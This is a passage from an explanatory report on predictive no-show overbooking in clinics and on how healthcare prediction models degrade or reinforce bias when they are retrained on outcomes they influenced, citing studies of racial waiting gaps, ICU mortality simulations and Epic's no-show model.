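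Zacharias and Pinedo (2014), in *Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows and Overbooking*, studied this problem for patients with different no-show probabilities. Shanklin and colleagues cite this paper to explain why the best schedule in their five-patient example gives the double-booked slot and the one after it to the patients least likely to come.

Some invented attendance rates for that example show why. Two of the five patients are reliable and come 90% of the time, and the other three come 60% of the time. Every visit takes exactly 30 minutes, and the clinic double-books the 9:30 slot in a session that runs from 9 to 11 a.m. If two of the less reliable patients share that slot, both turn up 36% of the time, compared with 81% for the two reliable patients. The 10 o'clock patient's attendance also matters, because an absence gives the doctor half an hour to catch up.

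In the first schedule below, the third of the less reliable patients has the 10 o'clock slot, and the reliable patients have the first and last slots. In the second, the less reliable patients have all three single slots.

| Average minutes | Less reliable patients share 9:30 | Reliable patients share 9:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Total waiting, all patients | 23.1 | 47.6 |
| Doctor's overtime | 5.8 | 8.7 |
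| Wait for a reliable patient who comes | 3.2 | 13.5 |
| Wait for a less reliable patient who comes | 9.6 | 13.0 |

The first schedule halves total waiting and reduces overtime, but it makes the less reliable patients wait three times as long as the reliable ones. These long waits fall on patients who came when the clinic was counting on them not to.

Using individual predictions seems to make overbooking more efficient. In one abstract in *Sample records for overbooking*, a page on the US government's science portal, predictive overbooking cut patients' waiting by at least 6%, overtime by 27% and total costs by 3% compared with common methods that overbook at a flat rate.

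These calculations treat the patient's chance of coming as fixed. *Health care overbooking cost minimization model* makes this assumption explicit. It contrasts reminders and education, which aim to change what patients do, with better scheduling, which assumes that their behaviour is hard to change. A program built on the second assumption cannot show a clinic that its schedule is putting patients off.

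### Longer waits for Black patients

If one racial group misses more appointments than another, predictive overbooking will give that group more of the bad slots, even if nobody intended it. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied this at a large US specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. They analysed the problem mathematically and tested their results on simulated and real data. Under standard predictive overbooking, the Black patients in their data set waited about 30% longer than the others.

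INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, presents the 30% as a finding about doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities in general, but the study supports it only for that data set. The gap elsewhere would depend on how strongly race correlates with no-shows and how much the clinic overbooks.

Samorani and colleagues then looked for schedules that were both fair and efficient. Shanklin and colleagues, a team that overlaps with theirs, report how the alternatives compared with the standard method:

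| Method | Racial gap in waiting | Increase in schedule cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | 0% | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic features | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | not statistically significant | 1% |

Dropping the predictions closes the gap because the clinic then assumes every patient is equally likely to come, but it can no longer choose sensible pairs to double-book. Removing features such as postcode, marital status and employment helps less than one might expect, because the model still uses each patient's record of missed appointments, which correlates with race.

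The other two methods keep the full predictions and change what the scheduling program tries to minimise. The race-aware objective replaces the waiting time of all patients with that of the racial group expected to wait longest. The race-unaware objective uses the waiting time of the individual patients expected to wait longest, whatever their race. The race-unaware objective is probably less efficient because it has to protect every high-risk patient, and it narrows the racial gap only to the extent that race and risk overlap. Samorani and colleagues conclude that the race-unaware methods fail to achieve both efficiency and fairness. Shanklin and colleagues, however, say that the race-unaware objective largely avoids the trade-off.

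The race-aware schedule shares the waiting more evenly between racial groups, but it still contains double-booked slots. Within each group, a clinic can still give those slots to the patients with the worst no-show scores.

The study measures fairness in waiting time but does not model whether patients who waited longer missed more appointments afterwards. It therefore covers only the part of a feedback loop that runs from the score to the patient's experience. Samorani suggested that a bad experience could lead to later no-shows, but did not test this. Shanklin and colleagues, relying on other researchers' work, describe a feedback loop in which patients who miss visits find care harder to get or less worth seeking. LaGanga and Lawrence (2005), in *Clinical Appointment Scheduling*, mention earlier suggestions that long clinic waits might increase no-shows, but their own overbooking model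 keeps the attendance rate fixed.

In the invented five-patient session, less reliable patients who came waited 6.4 minutes longer on average than reliable ones. For double-booking to match the 14-percentage-point effect of a late date in the earlier example, each of those extra minutes would have to raise the later no-show rate by about two points, which would be a remarkably strong effect. An average can hide a few very long waits, and one lost hour of pay may matter more than many short delays. Even so, lead time seems more likely than double-booking to cause a large self-fulfilling effect.

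### When overbooking shortens the wait

Supporters of overbooking focus on the patients who cannot get an appointment. LaGanga and Lawrence describe a community mental health centre where almost 30% of adult patients missed their appointments with psychiatrists, leaving slots unused while other patients had to wait for a later date. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) concedes that overbooking does not help the patient who misses needed care, but notes that someone else can be seen promptly in the empty slot. Healio's *predictive overbooking improves endoscopy scheduling* (2016) reports on a US veterans' clinic that predicted which patients would miss an endoscopy and offered their slots to others at short notice. Mark Reid, a biostatistician, told Healio that the main clinical benefit was a shorter wait for an appointment.

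Overbooking can also cause delays. LaGanga and Lawrence assume that if a clinic can see N patients in a session and a share S of booked patients turn up, it books N/S patients and spaces them closer together. A clinic with room for 20 patients and a 30% no-show rate would book about 29. Even when only 20 of them turn up, they may arrive in a bunch, so that patients wait early in the day and the doctor stays late.

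LaGanga and Lawrence ran 10,000 simulated sessions for each combination of clinic size and no-show rate. In one scenario, an extra patient was worth $110, each hour of average waiting cost $500 and each hour of overtime cost $80. A clinic with room for 50 patients gained from overbooking once the no-show rate passed about 15%, but a clinic with room for 10 gained only once it reached about 50%. When an hour of waiting or overtime cost ten times the value of an extra patient, overbooking did worse than not overbooking at every clinic size. They conclude that no-shows alone do not justify overbooking, because the result depends on the clinic's size, its no-show rate and how it weighs seeing more patients against waiting and overtime. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* cites a more favourable comparison, in which modest overbooking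 left less demand unmet than same-day scheduling and made better use of slots, but added some waiting and overtime.

None of these calculations includes the effect of a shorter backlog on attendance, which could be the strongest argument for overbooking. In the earlier example, the doctor has 2,400 patients, 20 slots and a ten-day backlog. With 20 bookings a day, 18.7 patients come and 19.2 new requests arrive, so the backlog grows. If the clinic books one extra patient each day, about 19.7 come and the backlog starts to shrink. On the MRI curve, a shorter backlog means fewer no-shows, so the backlog then shrinks faster. When it is down to one day, only 1.6% of patients miss their appointments and the clinic can stop overbooking.

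This benefit can outweigh the harm from double-booking if the patients in the worst slots share in it. Suppose overbooking cuts everyone's lead time from 30 days to 15. If the MRI curve reflects a causal effect of lead time, the no-show rate falls from 14.5% to 8.8%. A long wait in a double-booked slot would have to raise a patient's chance of missing the next visit by almost 6 percentage points to cancel this gain.

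The result is different if the clinic saves the early dates for patients with low risk scores. Suppose everyone used to wait 30 days, and after the clinic starts overbooking, patients with low scores wait 7 days and those with high scores wait 45. Among 2,000 identical patients, no-shows fall from 291 to 237, which the clinic would rightly count as an improvement. But among the 1,000 patients with high scores, no-shows rise from 145 to 188, so the same records would also show the prediction fulfilling itself.

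The gain also depends on the clinic's initial lead time. On the mental health curve, cutting the lead time from 45 days to 30 lowers the no-show rate only from 50.8% to 49.7%, because most of the increase in no-shows occurs within the first two weeks. Cutting it from three days to one lowers the rate from 25.2% to 18.8%. A clinic may see no gain if it uses the extra appointment slots to take on more patients, because the backlog then stays as long as before.

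A clinic can also shorten lead times without scoring patients. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *What Science Says About Scheduling Your Doctor's Appointment*, Nan Liu proposes limiting how far ahead patients can book, as a substitute for overbooking. He suggests a clinic with many no-shows and a two-week booking window might cut the window to seven days. If the curves reflect cause and effect, that would reduce the no-show rate for patients at the far end of the window from 8.3% to 4.9% at the MRI facility and from 43.4% to 34.5% at the mental health clinic. However, patients who can't get an appointment within the window may turn up without one, and Liu advises clinics with too many walk-ins to lengthen the window.

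## How the model's effects enter its next training set

Once a clinic uses a model to assign appointment slots, its records fill up with appointments the model helped arrange. The routing can affect what a patient's record contains and whether the patient has one at all.

### A label without a cause

A no-show label does not record why the patient missed the appointment, so a patient whose work shifts changed during a six-week wait gets the same label as one who forgot.

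In the earlier example of a worthless score, patients booked 45 days ahead missed far more visits than identical patients booked 7 days ahead. Suppose the score depended only on birthdays, so that everyone born between January and June got an early appointment. A new model trained on these records would predict more missed appointments for people born later in the year. If the developer tested the model on a random part of the same records, it would do well because those records contain the same pattern.

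Adding lead time as a feature would help only if each birthday group included both short and long waits for an appointment. Here everyone in one group waited 7 days and everyone in the other waited 45, so no calculation on these records can separate the effects of wait and birthday. Real clinics have more overlap, and Flagel lists lead time among the features that recur in no-show models, along with earlier no-shows, distance, age and type of insurance. The list does not include earlier double-booking, and a model without that feature cannot trace a no-show to a long wait that double-booking caused at the previous visit.

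### How one no-show can lead to more

The number of appointments a patient has already missed is one of the most informative features, and it can raise the patient's score even if the model is not retrained. Flagel cites a study of a US joint-replacement clinic in which the strongest predictors were earlier no-shows and whether the patient had confirmed the appointment.

Suppose a model gives a 15% no-show risk to a patient who has never missed an appointment, and the clinic gives worse slots to everyone above 20%. Many models add up risk factors as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). In this invented model, each earlier no-show adds 0.6 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

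| Earlier no-shows | Log-odds | Predicted risk | Slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | 15% | ordinary |
| 1 | −1.13 | 24% | worse |
| 2 | −0.53 | 37% | worse |
| 3 | 0.07 | 52% | worse |

The clinic now moves this patient's appointment and sends the letter to an old address. The patient misses it, the score rises to 24%, and the next appointment is in a worse slot. If that slot leads to another no-show, the score rises to 37%.

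In a hypothetical clinic, 1,000 identical patients miss 15% of visits in ordinary slots and 30% in worse ones, whatever their history. At the first visit, 150 of them don't show up. The clinic follows the model's score and gives worse slots to anyone who has missed a visit, from then on. By the tenth visit, about 77% of the patients have at least one no-show on file, and the no-show rate has risen from 15% to 26.5%. It would have stayed at 15% if the clinic had ignored the score.

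Retraining would make the model rely more on past no-shows. In the new records, patients with an earlier no-show miss 30% of their visits and the others miss 15%. If the new model records only whether a patient has an earlier no-show, the weight on that feature rises from 0.6 to about 0.89. The whole difference comes from the slots, but the model attributes it to the patients.

The loop continues after retraining only if the worse slots push the true no-show rate of patients with an earlier no-show above the clinic's 20% threshold. If the worse slots had no effect, these patients would still miss only 15% of visits, and retraining would reduce the weight on an earlier no-show to zero. If the worse slots raised the rate to 18%, the retrained model would predict 18%, and the patients would get ordinary slots again because they would be below the threshold.

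Counting only recent appointments would also weaken the feedback loop. If the model counted only the last three, a patient would need to attend three in a row to lose the high score. These patients would have a 61% chance of doing that in ordinary slots but only a 34% chance in worse ones.

A single clinic's labels may have less effect on a supplier's model. According to Flagel, the supplier trained the New York no-show model on more than 7 million appointments, so a few hundred avoidable no-shows at one clinic would barely change its weights. Those no-shows would still raise the patients' own scores if the model counts earlier no-shows.

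### Tests and orders as features

Models that predict illness also use features that staff create. A doctor who orders an urgent blood test at night is probably worried about the patient, so the order is evidence of concern even before the result arrives. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews 36 articles on methods for using such information and cites a study in which the timing of a laboratory test predicted death better than the result did.

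This can make a model look better at prediction than it is. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an early Epic model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model's AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. An updated version had an AUC of 0.82–0.92 across evaluations, and 0.80–0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics or relevant tests. Yang and colleagues caution that such cut-offs also change which patients and predictions are counted, so the drop does not directly measure how much the model's performance depended on staff's decisions.

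X-rays can carry similar clues. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients who were alike in age, pain and other personal characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched patients on the scanner and the priority of the order.

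These studies show that staff decisions help models predict. For a feedback loop, the model's own warning would also have to prompt the decision. For example, a sepsis warning might lead a nurse to request a blood test, and the request might raise the patient's score at the next update. The higher score would look like a second, independent sign that the patient was getting worse.

### Missing people and missing actions

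Some patients leave the records. Suppose a clinic has 800 patients who miss 10% of their visits and 200 who miss 40%, for an overall no-show rate of 16%. If long waits drive away half of the second group, the rate falls to about 13%. The clinic appears to have improved, but 100 people have stopped getting care there, and the next training set has no data on how they would have responded to better slots.

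Patients whom nobody refers or diagnoses are missing from the training data from the start. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed cases shape doctors' understanding of a disease, which then shapes whom they diagnose. If doctors look for a condition mainly in men, for instance, it will appear in their records to affect mainly men. Flagel raises a related concern about models trained on patients' replies to reminders. People without a stable phone, stable housing or fluent English send few replies, so these models will misjudge their risk.

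Training records may also omit what staff did. A clinic may record that a patient came but not that a receptionist phoned twice beforehand. If the records don't show that doctors withheld treatment, a patient's death can look like one that treatment failed to prevent. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that a prediction based on such records mixes the effects of a patient's own risk factors with those of the care that similar patients received.

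### When cost stands in for need

Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. NEJM Clinician reports that they had more than 100,000 patient-years of records from one large health system, as well as the algorithm's inputs, which did not include race. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which health systems treated as a measure of need. Because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

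That study found a badly chosen label and did not measure a feedback loop, but one could easily develop. For example, one patient's care might cost $9,000 a year, while an equally ill patient's costs $6,000 because that patient has more trouble getting appointments. If the health system offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first patient qualifies. If the extra visits add $1,000, the next records would show costs of $10,000 and $6,000, widening the gap in the patients' apparent need. The loop would run the other way if the extra care prevented an expensive hospital stay, because the patient who benefited would look less needy.

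A no-show is a similar proxy if a clinic uses it to measure reliability. A reliable patient can miss an appointment because the letter went to an old address.

### Retraining on deaths that a model caused

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, these patients therefore do not get ECMO, and they die. Developers then update the model with the new records, and it predicts a 0% chance of survival for this group.

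Before the update, the hospital could still have noticed that the model predicted 9 of every 100 such patients would live and that none did. Recalibrating the model on the new records closes that gap and removes the last sign of harm. Retraining closed the same kind of gap at the hospital that withdrew radiotherapy. The exclusion also hides any progress in ECMO. If better machines could now save 20% of these patients, the hospital's own records would not show it.

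*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described such feedback loops as not yet observed in healthcare, although researchers had noted them in predictive policing. With no real cases to study, Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated one in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020). They used the records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death.

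In one simulation, a model sometimes predicts death for a patient who would have survived. Doctors who trust the model switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the false alarm enters the next training set as a correct prediction. Wrongly predicting survival does not change the recorded outcome, because a patient who would die regardless of treatment still dies.

The model began with a false-positive rate of 20%, so it predicted death for a fifth of the patients who would have lived. When doctors always followed its predictions, this rate rose with each update. The AUC of a simple model stayed level through about 50 updates, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order while predicting death for more of them. Updating only on the newest data made the problem worse, and including the original records slowed the increase. In a comparison that followed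 the records year by year, a model that was never updated eventually did better than one updated on its own mistakes.

These results rest on the extreme assumption that every false alarm leads to a death. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die anyway, a 20% false-positive rate means 180 false alarms. The unit's deaths would therefore rise from 100 to 280, which staff would almost certainly notice. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and the false-positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time.

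A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), looked at how developers might slow the damage. A threshold chosen for the best initial results on a common accuracy measure produced a false-positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, gave a better model in the long run. Simpler models also degraded less when the initial error rate was high, because they were less able to memorise wrong labels.

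The same study explains why a silent trial cannot detect this problem. In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on current patients without showing staff the predictions. Nobody acts on the predictions, so they cannot change outcomes.

### Retraining on harm that a model prevented

A successful model can also make its own training data misleading. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical system that predicts whether a patient with sepsis will have a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The records then contain a high predicted risk followed by no drop, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

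Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, observed that the better a model and the care it prompts are, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. In reply, Sperrin and colleagues warned that a model updated on records of that care can rate high-risk patients as low-risk because treatment protected similar patients in the past.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this feedback mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. In one of their examples, a risk score correctly shows that a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. The next score is trained on the medicines patients were taking before the doctors intervened and the admissions recorded afterwards, so it underestimates the drug's danger.

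Repeated updating can make the predictions swing up and down, as at the hospital that introduced radiotherapy, even without a threshold. Suppose 40% of a group would miss their appointments without phone calls, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough calls to lower the true rate by half a point. The first model predicts 40%, so the calls bring the rate down to 20%. The second predicts 20%, which prompts fewer calls, and the rate rises to 30%. The next models predict 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and the predictions eventually settle near 26.7%. If each point of predicted risk lowered the rate by a full point, the predictions would keep alternating between 40% and 0%.

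Liley and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever a higher score always brings more help and more help always lowers risk. They also showed that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse predictions once people act on the scores.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) quantified this loss of validity in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. For one simulation, they split intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death and retrained it after each period. They assumed that a share of correct warnings saved the patient, and changed those patients' labels from death to survival.

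Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, one round of retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths both before and after retraining, the share of survivors who triggered false alarms rose from 56% to 73%. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds.

However, the simulation also assumed that staff neglected some low-risk patients, so that 1% of those whom the model had correctly expected to survive died. Because low-risk patients are numerous, this neglect changes about as many labels as the warnings do. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, preventing 5% of the 90 correctly predicted deaths changes four or five labels, and neglect changes about four. A few deaths among patients who looked healthy could be especially damaging, because a model that must catch 90% of deaths then has to flag many more such patients. Vaid and colleagues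 write that retraining can impair a model even without neglect, but neglect may explain much of this drop. When the share of warnings that saved a life rose from 5% to 50%, specificity (the share of survivors for whom the model raised no alarm) fell only from 48% to 41% on average.

One model can also affect another's training data. In a second simulation, a model that predicted kidney injury helped staff prevent some of the deaths that would have followed. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data for a new mortality model, 404 were linked to kidney injury. If half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

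*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025), a later study, examined a model already in use. CHARTwatch has predicted deterioration on medical wards at a Toronto hospital since 2020. The researchers followed 100 consecutive warnings, of which clinicians had expected 36, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They estimated from surveys and chart reviews how often a warning prevented the predicted outcome, and 10% was the closest to that estimate of the rates they had simulated.

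With values based on this hospital, they found that each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, although the effects added up over time. This is much less than the drop that Vaid and colleagues found after one retraining, even though the assumed success rate was twice as high. The simulations used different data and models, and the added neglect may also account for some of the gap. The 10% figure is uncertain because chart reviewers had to judge what would have happened without the warning.

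### Why retraining may misread successful outreach

Flagel expects a similar mistake if health systems use a patient's predicted attendance both to decide whom to contact and to estimate medical risk. Suppose 12% of pregnant women with a low attendance score have a serious complication, compared with 4% of other pregnant women. A hospital starts contacting the first group and offering them rides to appointments, which reduces their complication rate to 5%. The two groups now differ little in the new records, so a model retrained on those records gives attendance almost no weight. If the hospital then stops the outreach, the rate goes back to 12%. Flagel argues that this would happen but has not measured it. In his survey of the field, he found only three studies in which a system learned from the results of its own interventions.

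Retraining is the right response when risk has changed for reasons unrelated to the model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a test of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. If surgery had become safer for unrelated reasons, the predictions needed to be lowered. If surgeons had used the score to give high-risk patients better care, lower predictions could have led them to relax that care. The death rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

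### Repairing the records afterwards

One way to clean the training data is to remove patients whose outcomes the model may have changed. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping every patient for whom the model had predicted death worked almost as well as removing only the incorrect labels. But Vaid and colleagues found that removing patients whose warnings staff had acted on helped only partly and left fewer deaths to learn from. This method also required a record of which warnings those were. Without one, developers might have to discard everyone with a high score.

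Colacci and colleagues removed only patients who had a warning and then did not deteriorate, and report that this may help, but it could badly distort the predicted rates. Suppose 100 patients have warnings. Of these, 30 deteriorate and 70 do not, including 7 who avoided deterioration because the warning worked. Removing all 70 leaves only patients who deteriorated, so the new model may learn that patients like these face a risk close to 100%, even though its AUC could still look good.

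For no-shows, this kind of cleaning would mean removing everyone who got a worse slot because of a high score. The new model would then learn almost entirely from patients with low scores, and would have to extrapolate from them to predict how patients with high scores behave in ordinary slots.

Liley and colleagues suggest keeping the old score alongside the new one. Staff would first act on the old score, then use the new one to estimate the remaining risk. This gives the new score a clear meaning, but staff would have to repeat every earlier round of interventions, and under some assumptions the predictions become chaotic.

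Another option is to record what staff did and include it in the model. Lenert and colleagues recommend modelling the outcome and the intervention together, but Sperrin and colleagues reply that simply adding the intervention is not enough. Suppose staff phone 100 patients they are worried about, and 25 miss their visits, when 40 would have without the call. Of 100 other patients who get no call, 15 miss theirs. A simple model that compares the two groups will estimate that calls increase no-shows by 10 percentage points. Choosing at random whom to phone would avoid this mistake, which is why Flagel argues that a system that acts on its own predictions must randomise how it acts.

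## What clinic records show about missed appointments

The simulations assume that a late or double-booked slot makes patients more likely to miss a visit. Clinic records can show whether that is true, what staff do with a score, and whether the resulting no-shows raise the next score. Researchers have studied each of these links, but usually in different clinics.

### Short visits and long waits

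Patients who feel rushed at one visit may be less likely to attend the next. *Longer Appointment Duration Reduces Future Missed Appointments in Safety-Net Clinics* (2025) looked for this pattern in 14 Texas family practices where more than half the patients had no health insurance. The study used the two most recent consecutive appointments of 28,090 patients and counted a visit as missed if the patient did not appear, or cancelled or rescheduled less than two hours before. Each extra 15 minutes in the earlier appointment was associated with 10% lower odds of missing the later one (odds ratio 0.90), after adjustment for age, race, insurance, distance and several other factors.

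For a patient with a 25% chance of missing the visit, that would mean a drop to about 23%. Even if the link is causal, the clinics would have had to double the length of the average appointment, which lasted less than 15 minutes, to get this result. The link may not be causal, because clinics don't assign long appointments at random, and a patient who gets one may have a more serious problem and more reason to come back. The data also exclude patients who never booked again after a short visit.

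The study attributes its result to time with the doctor, but it measured scheduled minutes. Two patients who share a 15-minute slot may get seven minutes each, while the schedule still shows 15. If double-booking halved each patient's time and the odds ratio reflected cause and effect, a 25% risk of missing the next visit would rise to about 26%, which is too small an increase to drive much of a feedback loop.

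There are stronger reasons to suspect lead time. Wen-Jan Tuan and colleagues at Penn State College of Medicine studied 1,118,236 appointments at 15 family medicine clinics in Pennsylvania between 2019 and 2023. Patients missed 6.9% of them and cancelled another 6.8% late, according to HealthDay (2025). The best model had an AUC of 0.852 for no-shows, and lead time was the most important predictor. Medical Economics' *Can AI predict no-shows before they happen?* (2025) reports the AUC as 85.2% accuracy, but accuracy is a different measure. A model that predicted no missed appointments would have been about 93% accurate.

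The strongest predictor is not necessarily a cause. Still, Tuan and colleagues suggested that clinics could give high-risk patients shorter waits, which is the opposite of saving early appointment dates for reliable patients.

In the Texas records, patients whose two visits were 91 to 180 days apart had about half the odds of missing the second, compared with patients whose visits were at most two weeks apart. The gap between visits is not the same as lead time. Such associations can also be misleading, and it would be rash to conclude from this one that waiting makes people reliable. The researchers suggest that frequent visits strain patients' finances.

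Unlike age or distance, lead time is something the clinic helps set. The clinic also helps set appointment length, which *No-show Prediction Model Performance Among People With HIV* lists among the important features of a model for HIV clinics. If a clinic gives a late date to a patient with a high score, and the model uses lead time as a feature, the patient's score can rise again before the patient has missed any appointments.

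No-show rates may also depend on when a clinic sends reminders. University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire, an English hospital trust, noticed a spike in last-minute cancellations after sending patients two text messages. It found that messages 14 days and four days before the appointment worked best, because patients who couldn't come then cancelled early enough to rebook. No-shows in this group fell from 10% to 4%, according to NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024). The trust had no control group, and part of the fall may come from how no-shows are defined, because a patient who cancels ten days ahead doesn't count as one.

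### Why UCSF would not overbook by score

Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina explained on the *Health Affairs* blog in January 2020 why UCSF Health, the San Francisco hospital system, chose outreach over overbooking. UCSF had a strong financial motive to overbook because, by Murray's estimate in a HealthLeaders report, it lost about a quarter of a million appointment slots a year.

Epic's model used appointment details and the patient's earlier no-shows, but also ethnicity, religion, financial class and body mass index. Murray and her colleagues feared that overbooking based on these predictions would take care away from already disadvantaged patients. If both patients booked into a slot came, they would have to share a short appointment with a rushed doctor. *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, repeats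 one of their examples, in which a patient with obesity who has trouble getting around arrives on time and finds the slot overbooked.

The team then rebuilt the model without the personal characteristics, keeping the time of day, the day of the week, the lead time and the patient's earlier no-shows. Murray said it performed about as well as Epic's version. But someone who can't get time off work accumulates no-shows, so the no-show history still reflected much of the disadvantage the team had tried to remove. Samorani and colleagues had the same problem when they dropped socio-economic features from their scheduling model.

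UCSF therefore used the score only for outreach that could help the patient. The blog post also recommended flexible appointment times, video visits and help with childcare. No-shows in UCSF's pilot fell by an average of 9% in relative terms, so a department with a 20% no-show rate would have dropped to about 18%.

The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) warns that alleged double-booking based on Epic's tool could have started such a feedback loop among low-income patients. UCSF can't provide evidence of whether this happens, because it chose not to overbook patients based on their scores.

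Other UCSF researchers have since proposed using Epic's no-show scores to decide when to overbook. Blalock, Corona and colleagues (2026), in *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show*, studied 4,658 patients at a public hospital in San Francisco, 32.1% of whom missed their endoscopy. They suggest adding up the scores of everyone in a session and booking one extra patient when the expected number of no-shows passes a limit. The patients with the highest scores would not necessarily share a slot, but the sessions with many high-risk patients would still be the ones overbooked.

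### One model, three kinds of error

The endoscopy patients missed far more appointments than Epic's model predicted. Among those with a score of 10%, the fitted line gives a no-show rate of 29%. In other places, the same product's predictions have been wrong in other directions.

In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of a no-show prediction model on 92,457 primary care patients in Fort Worth, Texas. More than 142 healthcare organisations use the model. Its AUC in this test was only 0.58. Its average prediction was almost exactly right, but it overestimated risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk patients. By the researchers' measure of this error, a patient with a score of 40% would have about twice the odds of missing an appointment as a patient with a score of 10%,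 although the scores imply six times the odds.

| Setting | No-show rate | Epic's scores compared with actual no-shows |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Fort Worth | 23.0% | Right on average, but too extreme |
| Endoscopy, San Francisco | 32.1% | Too low |
| Many kinds of clinic, New York | 18.8% on days without severe weather | Mostly too high |

In Fort Worth, high-risk patients missed fewer appointments than the model predicted. If bad slots had been making high scores come true, we would expect their no-show rate to be close to the predictions. The result counts against a strong self-fulfilling effect but doesn't rule out a weaker one, because these patients might have missed even fewer visits in better slots. Outreach might also have prevented some no-shows, or the model may have been less accurate in Texas than in the clinics where Epic developed it.

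The model's measured benefit also depends on how a no-show is defined. Agovi and colleagues found that using the model to choose whom to contact had a modest benefit if the clinic contacted patients above a threshold between 20% and 30%. The benefit disappeared when they used the definition of a no-show from the model's second version. With errors of this size, a few extra no-shows caused by routing would be very hard to spot by comparing scores with outcomes.

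### What the New York log recorded

The New York deployment comes closest to showing how a clinic's actions feed back into a score. *A global log for medical AI* covers 2.9 million predictions for 791,319 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System between May and December 2025. It lists several ways schedulers could respond to a high score, including overbooking, outreach, prioritizing follow-up appointments and documenting repeated no-shows, and the choice varied by department. The published results do not compare departments that overbooked with departments that phoned patients, although that comparison would provide direct evidence about the feedback loop.

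Appointments that someone changed after booking had an average predicted risk 10.2 percentage points higher than appointments left alone, but their actual no-show rate was only 3.8 points higher. The model had apparently learned to give too much weight to changes as a predictor of no-shows.

Suppose a clinic moves an appointment for its own convenience, and this raises the patient's score from 15% to 25%. If the department double-books everyone above 20%, the patient now gets a shared slot because the clinic moved the appointment. The New York figures can't show how often this happens, because they don't separate changes the clinic wanted from changes the patient asked for.

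The model did better with outreach. The no-show rate was 4.3 percentage points lower among patients whom staff had called than among the others, and their predicted risk was 5.1 points lower. *Predicting Patient No-Shows*, a set of slides by Azara Healthcare about its own model, lists staff outreach and reminders among the features the company cannot yet include. The model does include the patient's history of no-shows. A model of this kind can raise a patient's predicted risk because of a missed visit without data on whether anyone sent a reminder.

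The same logging system recorded both halves of a feedback loop in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. A model there used lactate blood tests, among other data, to warn staff of circulatory failure. The chance that staff ordered a lactate test was 74% in the four hours after a warning, compared with 60% at other times. Among patients who were about to deteriorate, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the last test result grew older. So a warning may prompt a test, and a recent test goes with a higher predicted risk. The researchers caution that doctors may have ordered the tests because they had noticed the deterioration themselves.

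### England's back-up bookings

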